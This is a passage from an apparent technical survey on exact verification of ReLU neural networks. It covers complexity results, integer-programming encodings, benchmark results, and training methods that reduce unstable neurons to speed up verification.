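In the original proof, each input x had to satisfy max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c) ≤ c for some small c, which was meant to keep x within c of 0 or 1. It doesn't. With c = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0 and the input passes. Sälzer and Lange use max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) instead, which is the distance from x to ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and at 1. (Katz's group also repaired the gadget in an extended version of their paper.)

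The complete network has one hidden layer of 11 neurons, two for each input and one for each clause. Its output y is the sum of the four distances minus the three penalties. y is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

| Inputs x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sum of distances | Penalties | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
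| 0, 1, 0.9, 0.2 | 1.7 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.7 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

This is a standard verification problem in which the input set is a box centred on (½, ½, ½, ½) with ε = ½, and the property is y < 2. The first row of the table is both a counterexample and an assignment that makes the formula true. If no assignment makes a formula true, the property holds and the verifier has to prove it. A formula with n variables and m clauses translates into a network with 2n + m neurons and a threshold of n/2, so the translation takes little time.

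All 11 neurons are unstable over this box, which allows up to 2,048 activation patterns. Many of these can't occur, because the two neurons that measure an input's distance from ½ are never on together. Splitting on these neurons divides the box according to whether each input lies above or below ½. This gives 16 combinations, one for each truth assignment to the four variables, so the verifier is in effect trying out the assignments.

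NP-completeness also requires a quick way to check a claim that a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues proposed running the network on the counterexample, but its coordinates are real numbers, and they gave no argument that a reasonable number of digits is enough. Sälzer and Lange avoid this problem by recording the activation pattern, one bit per neuron, which leaves a single linear program to solve. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also gives a limit on the number of digits needed. Neither argument provides a similarly short certificate that a property is true.

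### What the theorem implies

Verification can be hard even when the network is simple. The 11-neuron example shows that one hidden layer and one output are enough, and Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. However, if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the problem grows, verification takes polynomial time, because the number of activation patterns is also limited.

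The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks. Unless P = NP, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some family of networks. We can't conclude from this that a typical trained network belongs to such a family, or predict how long it will take to verify a particular network. Networks aren't trained to contain clause gadgets, and the input box in the proof spans the full range of every input, while most robustness questions cover only a small part of it.

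### Random noise on the weights

The 11-neuron network also depends on its output reaching exactly 2, which a slight change to one weight could prevent. If all hard networks depended on such exact values, a little random noise on the weights would make them easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method can be very slow on specially constructed problems but is fast in practice. Smoothed analysis explains this by adding random noise to a worst-case problem and averaging the running time over the noise.

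In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved that adding noise to a network's parameters does not make verification easy in general. In the paper's model, an adversary picks the network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noisy values are then rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the threshold do not change. The verifier must be correct on every noisy network, but its running time is judged only by the average.

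The theorem rules out a verifier whose average running time is polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ for every network the adversary might pick. It assumes that fast randomised algorithms, which may err with a small probability, cannot solve every problem in NP. This assumption is standard, though slightly stronger than the usual one, which covers only algorithms that don't use randomness. The result already holds with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005).

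The proof needs formulas for which noise doesn't change the answer. Soltanalian builds a network with four neurons per clause (plus one that plays no part in the logic), whose largest output is a third of the number of clauses that can be true together. By an earlier theorem, it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second, so a threshold of 190 is at least 10 away from both. By the paper's bounds, noise with σ = 2⁻¹¹ shifts the output by at most about 5 on average.

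The gap and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so larger networks don't become more fragile. For m clauses, the probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). This bound doesn't apply to a formula that fails by only one clause. In a numerical check of the bound, the noise level that such a formula could tolerate fell from about 0.001 to less than 0.00001 as the network grew by a factor of 128.

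The adversary still starts from an artificial network, so the result doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify. It also doesn't rule out fast methods for networks with few inputs or few unstable neurons, as Soltanalian points out.

### Logic formulas as a benchmark

The yearly verification competition includes a set of such networks, called sat_relu. Its author generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, so the correct answer to every instance is known in advance. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each network has one hidden layer with two neurons per variable and one per clause, as in the example above, so the largest possible network has 700 hidden neurons. A second output is used to reject inputs other than 0 and 1.

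Ladner and colleagues list four verifiers that solved all 100 instances in 2026, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per instance: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck. Three other tools, ACT, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but together proved only one of the 50 true properties. Proving a property requires ruling out every possible counterexample rather than finding one.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns how the time grows as formulas get larger. Random formulas with 100 variables are small for modern logic solvers. But if the benchmark's neurons behave like those in the example, nearly all of them are unstable, and the 2^U limit for the largest networks is far above ACAS Xu's. A large number of unstable neurons therefore doesn't necessarily make a network hard to verify in practice.

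### ACAS Xu in 2026

The competition still uses the ten original ACAS Xu properties. It checks the first four on all 45 networks and each of the others on one, which makes 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a tool called PyRAT each solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The 186 instances include the five on which Reluplex timed out. Under the time limit, a tool could spend at most about six hours on the whole set.

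Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors. But nnenum solved 183 instances on ordinary processors, with a penalty on one. Better bounds also matter. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines a PGD attack with α-CROWN bounds and never splits, produced 54 of the 139 proofs.

Because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. Halving the range of one input can tighten the bounds on many neurons at once. PyRAT uses this method on small problems. Agate, an early-stage tool, combines it with plain interval arithmetic and proved 85 of the properties. Input splitting becomes impractical when there are many inputs. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

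## Integer programming on handwritten-digit classifiers

A verifier for handwritten-digit classifiers has to split on neurons rather than pixels. In a study first released in 2017 and published in 2019, Tjeng and colleagues separated the effect of unstable neurons from that of network size. Their verifier, MIPVerify, took longer on a network with 500 ReLUs than on one with 48,064.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

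MIPVerify translates the network into a mixed-integer program. This is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values, and commercial solvers such as Gurobi handle it directly. The weights, the input box and the stable neurons are already linear. An unstable neuron needs a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Four inequalities connect a to the pre-activation z, its limits l and u, and the output h:

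h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 turns the third inequality into h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0. The second inequality then requires z ≤ 0, which is correct for a neuron that is off. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which adds no further constraint because z is never below l.

When a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z, which with h ≥ z gives h = z. The first inequality then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes h ≤ u, which adds no further restriction. Together, the two settings of a reproduce the ReLU exactly.

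If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities describe the triangle relaxation. h can be largest where its two upper limits are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the top side of the triangle. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) give the proof in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*.

In the two-neuron network at ε = 4, neuron 2 has l = −2 and u = 6. The relaxed program reaches its lowest margin, −0.25, at x = −1 with a = 1/8, where both upper limits on h₂ equal 0.75. Since a must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on), the solver creates a subproblem for each value. This is the same split on neuron 2 that completed the proof by hand.

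An integer-programming solver repeats this step automatically, solving a linear program for each subproblem and branching on a fractional variable whenever the result is inconclusive. Each neuron that a verifier can prove stable halves the worst-case number of subproblems, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out.

MIPVerify also checks all nine incorrect digits in a single program, which looks for an input where the highest of their scores exceeds the correct digit's score. A maximum over several scores is not linear either, and it needs a binary variable for each class that could still have the highest score. If the upper limit on one class's score is below the lower limit on another's, the first class cannot have the highest score, so MIPVerify leaves it out.

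On small digit classifiers, MIPVerify found the nearest counterexample 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so different hardware may explain part of the gap.

### Tightening the bounds in steps

The solver needs l and u for every neuron before it can start. MIPVerify can compute them by interval arithmetic, or by solving two linear programs per neuron, which minimise and maximise z with the earlier neurons relaxed to triangles. Linear programming takes longer, so progressive bound tightening uses it only on neurons that interval arithmetic leaves open:

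1. Compute the upper limit by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or less, the neuron is always off, so stop.
2. Compute the lower limit by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or more, the neuron is always on, so stop.
3. Otherwise repeat both steps with linear programming, keeping the tighter limit each time.

Stopping early costs nothing, because the constraint for a stable neuron (h = 0 or h = z) doesn't contain l or u.

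Tjeng and colleagues measured what each part of this preparation contributes by removing one part at a time. They used a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The network had 4,804 ReLUs, and ε was 0.1. The times are averages per test image.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 |
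| Linear programming for every neuron | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds ignore the input box | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 |
| Symmetric limits | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The version with symmetric limits replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u, as several earlier verifiers did. For neuron 1 of the two-neuron network, this would change the limits from −1 and 7 to −7 and 7, and increase the largest gap between the triangle and the ReLU from 0.875 to 3.5.

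The version that ignores the input box computes the bounds l and u as if every pixel could take any value from 0 to 1, and imposes the box around the actual image only afterwards. A verifier can compute these bounds once and reuse them for every image. Even excluding the 3,593 seconds that this computation took, the average total time per image rose 16-fold, and solving took about 700 times as long.

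The network, the images and ε were the same in both versions, so the extra time came entirely from looser bounds. The experiment doesn't show how much of that time was due to additional unstable neurons, wider triangles, or rival classes that the looser bounds no longer ruled out.

Bounds can be tighter still if the verifier solves an integer program for every neuron, without relaxing the earlier neurons. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, compared these bounds with linear-programming bounds on 96 digit classifiers. The linear-programming bounds were usually close to the integer ones and took much less time to compute. But the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, a network with ten hidden layers, the linear-programming bound was twice the integer one.

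They then used both kinds of bound, along with a very crude third kind, to search for counterexamples at ε = 0.18 with a one-hour limit. The crude bounds worked about as well as the others on shallow networks, but the integer bounds gave the best results on the deepest ones. Badilla and colleagues suggest using crude bounds in the first layers, linear programming in the middle layers and integer programming in the last layers.

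In the experiment by Plate and colleagues, tighter bounds made the solver faster but hardly raised the number of problems it finished within its time limit.

### Network size and unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues used the full verifier to compare five digit classifiers at ε = 0.1. Two were trained with adversarial training, on inputs found by an attack such as PGD. The other three were trained with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss over the input box. All figures except the total number of ReLUs are averages per image.

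| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Rival classes ruled out early | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 s |
| Two layers of 200 | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 s |
| One layer of 500 | certified, by another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 s |

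The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long to verify. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as either of them, but fewer than 1% are unstable, and it took about a third as long as the adversarially trained small one. The network with 500 ReLUs, about 60% of them unstable, was the slowest of the five.

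The total number of ReLUs is therefore a poor predictor of verification time. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better predictor, but it doesn't put the five networks in the right order. The network with 298 unstable ReLUs took almost seven times as long to verify as the one with 312, and more than twice as long as the one with 546.

The number of rival classes ruled out early may explain part of this. For the network of 500 ReLUs, the bounds ruled out none of the nine rivals, leaving all of them to the solver. For the large convolutional network, they ruled out nearly seven on average. Tjeng and colleagues say that the time depends on both the number of rivals ruled out and the number of unstable neurons, but five networks are too few to separate the two effects. Unstable neurons also loosen the bounds on the output scores, which makes rivals harder to rule out, so some of the apparent effect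 of the rivals may come from unstable neurons.

The work also varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. On the small certified network, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching. On its adversarially trained counterpart, it settled at least half without branching, but explored more than 20,000 subproblems for one image in a hundred. About 3% of the images on that network and 16% on the 500-ReLU network reached the 1,200-second time limit, so the true averages for these two networks are higher than those in the table.

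Verification time also depends on factors other than the number of unstable neurons, such as the choice of solver. On the small certified network, Gurobi took 3.5 seconds per image, while the free solvers Cbc and GLPK took 19 and 36 seconds.

Verification time also depends on the network's weights. In the network of 500 ReLUs, many weights were close to zero. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% in the first layer and 25% in the second to exactly zero, the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on unmodified images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. They suggest that the speedup came from a smaller integer program and fewer rounding problems. They don't report how many neurons were unstable afterwards, so a drop in that number may also have contributed.

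Verifying the largest network in the study, a classifier of colour photographs with 107,496 ReLUs, took only 15 seconds per image, although the network had 1,906 unstable neurons. But it misclassified 73% of the unmodified photographs, and each of those photographs is itself a counterexample. Liao and colleagues use this network as their easy case. In their test, α,β-CROWN decided every image and took two seconds per image. On a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, trained without regard for verification, the same tool left half the images undecided after up to 2,000 seconds each.

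Removing stable neurons shows more directly how much they slow verification. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) deletes every neuron that is always off over the input box and merges those that are always on into at most one for each neuron in the next layer. The reduced network gives exactly the original's output for every input in the box. It had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average, but α,β-CROWN became only about 1.5 times faster. The stable neurons did slow the verifier, because it has to pass bounds through them in every subproblem, but far less than their number would suggest.

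### Neurons that need no binary variable

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) show in *SART* (sign-absolute reformulation theory) that complete verification is possible with fewer than one binary variable per unstable neuron. The variables saved are in the last hidden layer, whose outputs feed directly into the margin.

In the two-neuron network, the margin is f = 0.5 + h₁ − h₂, so h₁ has a positive weight. Suppose neuron 1 has only the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x + 1, with no upper limit and no binary variable. These constraints allow h₁ to exceed its true value, but that would raise f, which the solver minimizes. At the minimum, h₁ therefore equals the larger of 0 and x + 1, which is its true value.

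The reason is that the ReLU is convex. The region on and above its graph has no dents, so linear constraints describe it exactly. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira, 2026) adds the condition that the objective must penalise values that are too high. Neuron 2 doesn't meet this condition because h₂ has a negative weight, so a value that is too high lowers f. Neuron 2 therefore has to keep its binary variable.

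At ε = 4, then, both neurons are unstable but the program has one binary variable:

- With a = 0, h₂ = 0 and x ≤ 0, so f = 0.5 + h₁ ≥ 0.5.
- With a = 1, h₂ = x and x ≥ 0, so f ≥ 0.5 + (x + 1) − x = 1.5.

The lower of the two results is 0.5, the true minimum. This is also why the proof by hand did not require splitting on neuron 1.

Xu, Zhang and Du derive the rule by writing the ReLU as (z + |z|)/2. When a function is minimised, an absolute value in it needs a binary variable only if its coefficient is negative. For maximisation the signs swap, so computing an upper bound on f would need a binary variable for neuron 1 but not for neuron 2.

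The paper gives the saving as 50% of the last layer's binary variables, which holds when both a lower and an upper bound are computed. With p unstable neurons of positive weight and n of negative weight, the standard encoding uses p + n variables for each bound, while the new one uses n for the lower bound and p for the upper. A robustness proof needs only the lower bound on the margin, so the saving is p variables, which can be anywhere from none to all of the last layer's binary variables, depending on the signs of the weights.

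The paper's advice on network design also depends on whether one bound or both are needed. Xu, Zhang and Du prove that the worst case for computing both bounds, on the order of 2^p + 2^n for p positive and n negative weights, is smallest when the two kinds of weight are balanced. With ten unstable neurons, an even split gives 64 cases and a nine-to-one split gives 514. For the lower bound alone, though, nine positive weights and one negative would leave only two cases. Xu, Zhang and Du say they have no experimental evidence that balanced networks are easier to verify.

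In practice, the saving may be smaller than might be expected from the number of variables. In the standard encoding, once h₁ has its true value, either a = 0 or a = 1 always fits, so a fractional a for neuron 1 doesn't loosen the bound. The solver may still waste time branching on a, and removing the variable prevents that.

### Why earlier layers are different

A neuron in an earlier layer affects the margin only through later neurons, and usually in both directions. Suppose raising its output g can raise the outputs of two neurons in the last layer, one that adds to the margin and one that subtracts from it. If g had no upper limit, the solver could set it too high wherever the subtraction outweighs the addition, and so reach a margin below the true minimum.

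Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, copy neurons to separate their positive and negative effects on the output. One copy keeps only the connections through which a higher value raises the output, and another keeps only those through which a higher value lowers it. Also sorting the neurons by the signs of their outgoing weights can require up to four copies of each. They did this to merge similar neurons into a smaller, approximate network. In an exact encoding, the copies that lower the output still need binary variables, so copying doesn't remove the difficulty.

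Xu, Zhang and Du state that the number of binary variables in earlier layers can't be reduced unless P = NP. This can only be true of networks in general, since Liu and colleagues note that a network whose weights after the first layer are all zero or positive can have its output minimised by a linear program, with no binary variables. In such a network, raising a hidden neuron's value never lowers the output. Ordinary classifiers don't have this form, and even if the scores used no negative weights after the first layer, a margin would, because it subtracts one score from another.

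### Applying the rule layer by layer

The rule becomes more useful when a verifier computes limits for the hidden neurons. To find l and u for one of them, the verifier treats its pre-activation as the output, which makes the layer before it the last hidden layer. The verifier needs no binary variables for neurons in that layer with positive weights when computing l, or for those with negative weights when computing u. Across the two computations, this removes half of the layer's binary variables. The verifier can then use the tighter limits to show that later neurons are stable, which removes their binary variables as well.

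LayerABS, the verifier that Xu, Zhang and Du built on this idea, works in three stages and goes on to the next only if the property is still undecided:

1. It propagates linear bounds through the whole network with DeepPoly, a method similar to CROWN, and uses no binary variables.
2. It encodes the last two layers exactly and keeps the linear bounds for the earlier ones.
3. It encodes the whole network exactly.

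On a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, the first stage proved 32 of 100 images robust. The second stage proved another 49 and ran out of time on ten. The remaining nine went to the full encoding, which proved one robust, found a counterexample for another and timed out on seven.

The first test used the new encoding without the stages, on ten networks with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds. The encoding reduced the average time by 1.8% to 23.5% compared with a standard integer program, or by 10.0% to 34.4% when timeouts were excluded. On seven hard images with a limit of 20,000 seconds, it reduced the time by about a fifth to three-fifths.

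The standard program, as printed in the paper, uses the symmetric limits −M and M, which had made MIPVerify more than a thousand times slower. The new encoding uses the same limits, so neither encoding has an advantage, but the saving could differ with separate limits l and u.

The complete LayerABS verifier made larger gains. Across six digit classifiers, it took 33.9% to 58.3% less time than MIPVerify, 35.4% to 74.5% less than Marabou (the successor to Reluplex), and 6.3% to 66.7% less than β-CROWN (the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN). The table gives average seconds per image for three of the networks, with the number of timeouts out of 100 in brackets. It includes a version of LayerABS with the same stages but the standard encoding.

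| Verifier | 5 layers of 50 | 6 layers of 100 | 9 layers of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerABS, new encoding | 396 (13) | 440 (17) | 777 (25) |
| LayerABS, standard encoding | 424 (15) | 465 (17) | 812 (26) |
| MIPVerify | 600 (20) | 925 (34) | 1,199 (47) |
| Marabou | 1,004 (48) | 1,214 (58) | 1,203 (60) |
| β-CROWN on a graphics processor | 1,047 (53) | 990 (49) | 830 (41) |

Most of LayerABS's gain over MIPVerify comes from its stages. On the network with six layers of 100, LayerABS with the standard encoding cuts the time from 925 to 465 seconds, and the new encoding cuts it by another 25 seconds. Across all six networks, changing the encoding within LayerABS reduced the time by 2.8% to 8.6%.

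The comparison with β-CROWN is harder to interpret because nearly all of β-CROWN's average time comes from timeouts. It also returned no counterexamples on any of the six networks, whereas LayerABS found 12 on the network with five layers of 50 neurons. No proof exists for those images, so running a quick attack first might have saved β-CROWN much of that time.

### Using binary variables for only a few neurons

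The second stage of LayerABS succeeds so often because many unstable neurons can stay relaxed without making the proof fail. Liao and colleagues go further by choosing individually which neurons to encode exactly. Their verifier first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to resolve the easy images. For the rest, it computes bounds one neuron at a time by solving small integer programs, in which only a few earlier neurons have binary variables and the others keep their triangle relaxations.

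To choose the few neurons to encode exactly, the verifier solves one linear program with every neuron relaxed. It then uses which neurons are on or off at the solution, where the relaxed bound is worst, to estimate how much encoding each neuron exactly could improve the bound. For the same accuracy, this method needed about one-sixth as many binary variables as an earlier one that considered only the size of the outgoing weights.

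The partial method is sound but incomplete, since some neurons always stay relaxed. Under a realistic time limit, it still proved more images robust than a complete encoding did. On the digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, at ε = 0.026, a full integer program proved 40% of the images robust and took about 6,100 seconds per image. Attacks had found counterexamples or misclassifications for only 10%, so half the images remained undecided. Across six hard networks, including one with 16,634 ReLUs, the partial method took between 46 and 417 seconds per image on average and left 8% to 15% of images undecided, compared with 20% to 58% for α,β-CROWN with a limit of 2,000 seconds.

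## Adding and removing unstable neurons on purpose

In Tjeng and colleagues' comparison of digit classifiers, networks with more unstable neurons tended to take longer to verify. Those networks also differed in their weights and in how many rival classes the bounds ruled out, so the comparison can't show that unstable neurons made verification slower. A better test is to change the number of unstable neurons deliberately. Several groups have trained networks to have fewer of them, and one has rewritten trained networks to have more without changing what the networks compute.

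### A penalty for instability

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Xiao and colleagues added a term to the loss that is larger for unstable neurons. A neuron is stable when its limits l and u have the same sign, so the natural choice would be −sign(u)·sign(l). But this function is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient gives training no direction to follow. They replaced it with a smooth version:

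penalty = −tanh(1 + u·l)

Because tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, the penalty is close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron and close to 1 for a clearly unstable one.

| l | u | u·l | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.76 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.46 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | 0.76 |
| −1 | 7 | −7 | 1.00 |

The last row has the limits of neuron 1 in the two-neuron network at ε = 4. The penalty changes fastest with u·l at u·l = −1 and is almost flat at −7, so it acts mainly on neurons that are already close to stable.

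For an unstable neuron, the triangle relaxation has area −u·l/2, so lowering the penalty also shrinks the triangles of neurons that stay unstable. This can speed up verification even if the number of unstable neurons doesn't change.

The limits l and u come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training. For small networks, Xiao and colleagues improved it by cancelling shared terms wherever neurons are always on, much as linear bound propagation does. Interval limits can be loose, so the penalty also applies to some stable neurons.

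To isolate the effect, they trained digit classifiers that differed only in the weight of the penalty, and verified them with MIPVerify at ε = 0.1 on all 10,000 test images. Without the penalty, the network had 278 unstable neurons and the solving time was 6.4 seconds. With a weight of 0.0005, it had about 45 unstable neurons (16% as many) and the solving time was about 0.1 seconds (65 times faster). Test accuracy, the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly, fell by one percentage point.

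Removing about 230 unstable neurons reduces the worst-case number of subproblems by a factor of about 10⁷⁰. The 65-fold speedup is far smaller because the solver was already exploring only a tiny fraction of those subproblems.

Xiao and colleagues also chose lighter penalties that reduced accuracy less. The table shows the change for networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values in the photographs run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to 2.

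| Images and ε | Unstable neurons | Solving time | Proved robust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 91.58 → 94.33% | 98.94 → 98.68% |
| Digits, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 86.45 → 89.79% | 98.40 → 98.10% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 77.99 → 80.68% | 97.75 → 97.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 45.53 → 45.93% | 64.64 → 61.12% |
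| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 7.09 → 20.27% | 50.69 → 40.45% |

Solving became 4 to 13 times faster on digits, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. On photographs, solving became 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, but accuracy fell by 3.5 and 10.2 points.

These speedups leave out the time MIPVerify spends computing the bounds l and u before it starts to solve. For the digit classifier at ε = 0.1, the time to compute the bounds fell from 9.6 to 5.0 seconds, and the total time fell from about 16 to 5.5 seconds, a threefold speedup. When few unstable neurons remain, computing the bounds takes nearly all the time. On a larger digit classifier trained with the penalty, it took 157 seconds per image, while solving took 0.27 seconds.

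### More proofs from a less accurate network

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images that the verifier proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%. The gain came mainly from images on which the verifier had previously run out of time, as timeouts fell from 26% of images to 2.5%. The network itself may have become less robust. Before the penalty, the true share of robust images was between the 7.09% that the verifier proved and the 31.28% that survived a PGD attack. Afterwards, it was between 20.27% and 22.74%, because the verifier found counterexamples for nearly all the images it did not prove robust.

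The loss of accuracy suggests that unstable neurons can be useful. If every neuron is stable around an image, the network is linear over the whole box, and requiring this around many images restricts the functions the network can learn. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust photograph classifier may need more unstable neurons than a robust digit classifier.

Networks with more unstable neurons did not always take longer to verify. In one variant at ε = 0.3, Xiao and colleagues computed the penalty from plain interval bounds. The resulting digit classifier had 179 unstable neurons, compared with 161 in the network without the penalty, yet its average solving time was 6.4 seconds instead of 11.8. Smaller triangles could explain this, as could the larger number of counterexamples the verifier found, since those can be quick to find. Xiao and colleagues report that solving time correlated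 strongly with the number of unstable neurons and the total number of variables, but that some images took a long time despite having few binary variables.

### Sparse weights

Xiao and colleagues had already made the networks in these comparisons much easier to verify before they added the stability penalty. They had made the weights sparse, meaning that many were exactly zero, and had replaced some of the neurons. The table shows the digit classifier at ε = 0.1, with each row adding one step to those above it.

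| Training step | Unstable neurons | Computing bounds | Solving | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s | 19.00% |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 505 | 79 s | 22.0 s | 82.17% |
| Smallest weights set to zero | 503 | 19 s | 11.7 s | 89.13% |
| Rarely switching neurons replaced | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.4 s | 91.58% |
| Stability penalty | 101 | 5.0 s | 0.49 s | 94.33% |

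The first row is not directly comparable with the others. Its network was so slow to verify that Xiao and colleagues tested only the first 100 images, with a limit of one hour each. For the other networks they used all 10,000 images and a limit of two minutes, and counted each timeout as 120 seconds. The fall from 2,970 to about 12 seconds is therefore not a 250-fold speedup. A safer comparison is the share of proofs, which rose from 19% within an hour to 89% within two minutes, before any step aimed directly at stability.

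The penalty on the size of weights, called ℓ₁ regularisation, adds the absolute values of all weights to the loss and so pushes many of them towards zero. It also removed two-thirds of the unstable neurons. In the first layer, changing every input by up to ε can move a neuron's pre-activation by at most

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

in either direction. Shrinking the weights narrows the range between l and u, and a narrower range is less likely to contain zero. This step therefore can't tell us whether sparsity or stability made verification faster.

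The next step, setting every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero, left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged but nearly halved the solving time and cut the time for computing bounds by three-quarters. Sparse weights give the solver smaller linear programs, which helps even when it has the same number of neurons to split. Tjeng and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for their speedup from zeroing weights.

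In the fourth step, Xiao and colleagues replaced neurons that almost never switch. A neuron that was on for fewer than 10% of the training images became a constant zero, and one that was off for fewer than 10% became linear. This removed 225 unstable neurons and made solving 1.8 times faster. The stability penalty then removed 177 more and made solving a further 13 times faster. A given reduction in unstable neurons therefore does not bring a fixed speedup, even within one sequence of networks. The comparison does separate the penalty's effect from that of the earlier steps, because the networks with and without the penalty had both been through those steps.

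### Training neurons to behave consistently

The stability penalty depends on interval bounds, which are loose in deep networks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used no bounds in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. They call a neuron consistent between two inputs if it is on for both or off for both. During training, their method searches the box for an altered image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on the original, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

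A count of consistent neurons has no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues use a smooth measure instead. They treat a layer's pre-activations for each image as a vector and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The loss gives more weight to layers with few neurons and also penalises differences between the two outputs. Like a PGD attack, the search can miss inputs, so a neuron that looks consistent in training may still be unstable when a verifier bounds it.

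They trained digit classifiers for ε = 0.3 and verified them with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table shows results at ε = 0.2 for a network with about 170,000 parameters and one with 1.9 million. TRADES and PGD training are forms of adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Stable neurons | Proved robust | Survived PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
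| Small | TRADES | 27.7% | 85.6% | 96.0% | 20.8 s |
| Small | PGD | 66.1% | 71.3% | 88.8% | 30.2 s |
| Small | Stability penalty | 20.5% | 71.8% | 95.8% | 39.1 s |
| Small | Consistency | 68.0% | 91.8% | 96.4% | 8.7 s |
| Large | TRADES | 17.2% | 2.3% | 96.1% | 111.8 s |
| Large | PGD | 10.0% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 113.0 s |
| Large | Stability penalty | 4.3% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 113.1 s |
| Large | Consistency | 68.7% | 46.3% | 96.0% | 68.4 s |

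Consistency training produced the largest share of stable neurons and the most proofs in both networks. The two networks trained this way classified 98.9% and 99.0% of unmodified images correctly, each 0.3 percentage points below the most accurate alternative. On the large network, the attack failed on about 96% of images under every training method, so differences in robustness are unlikely to explain why consistency training led to so many more proofs.

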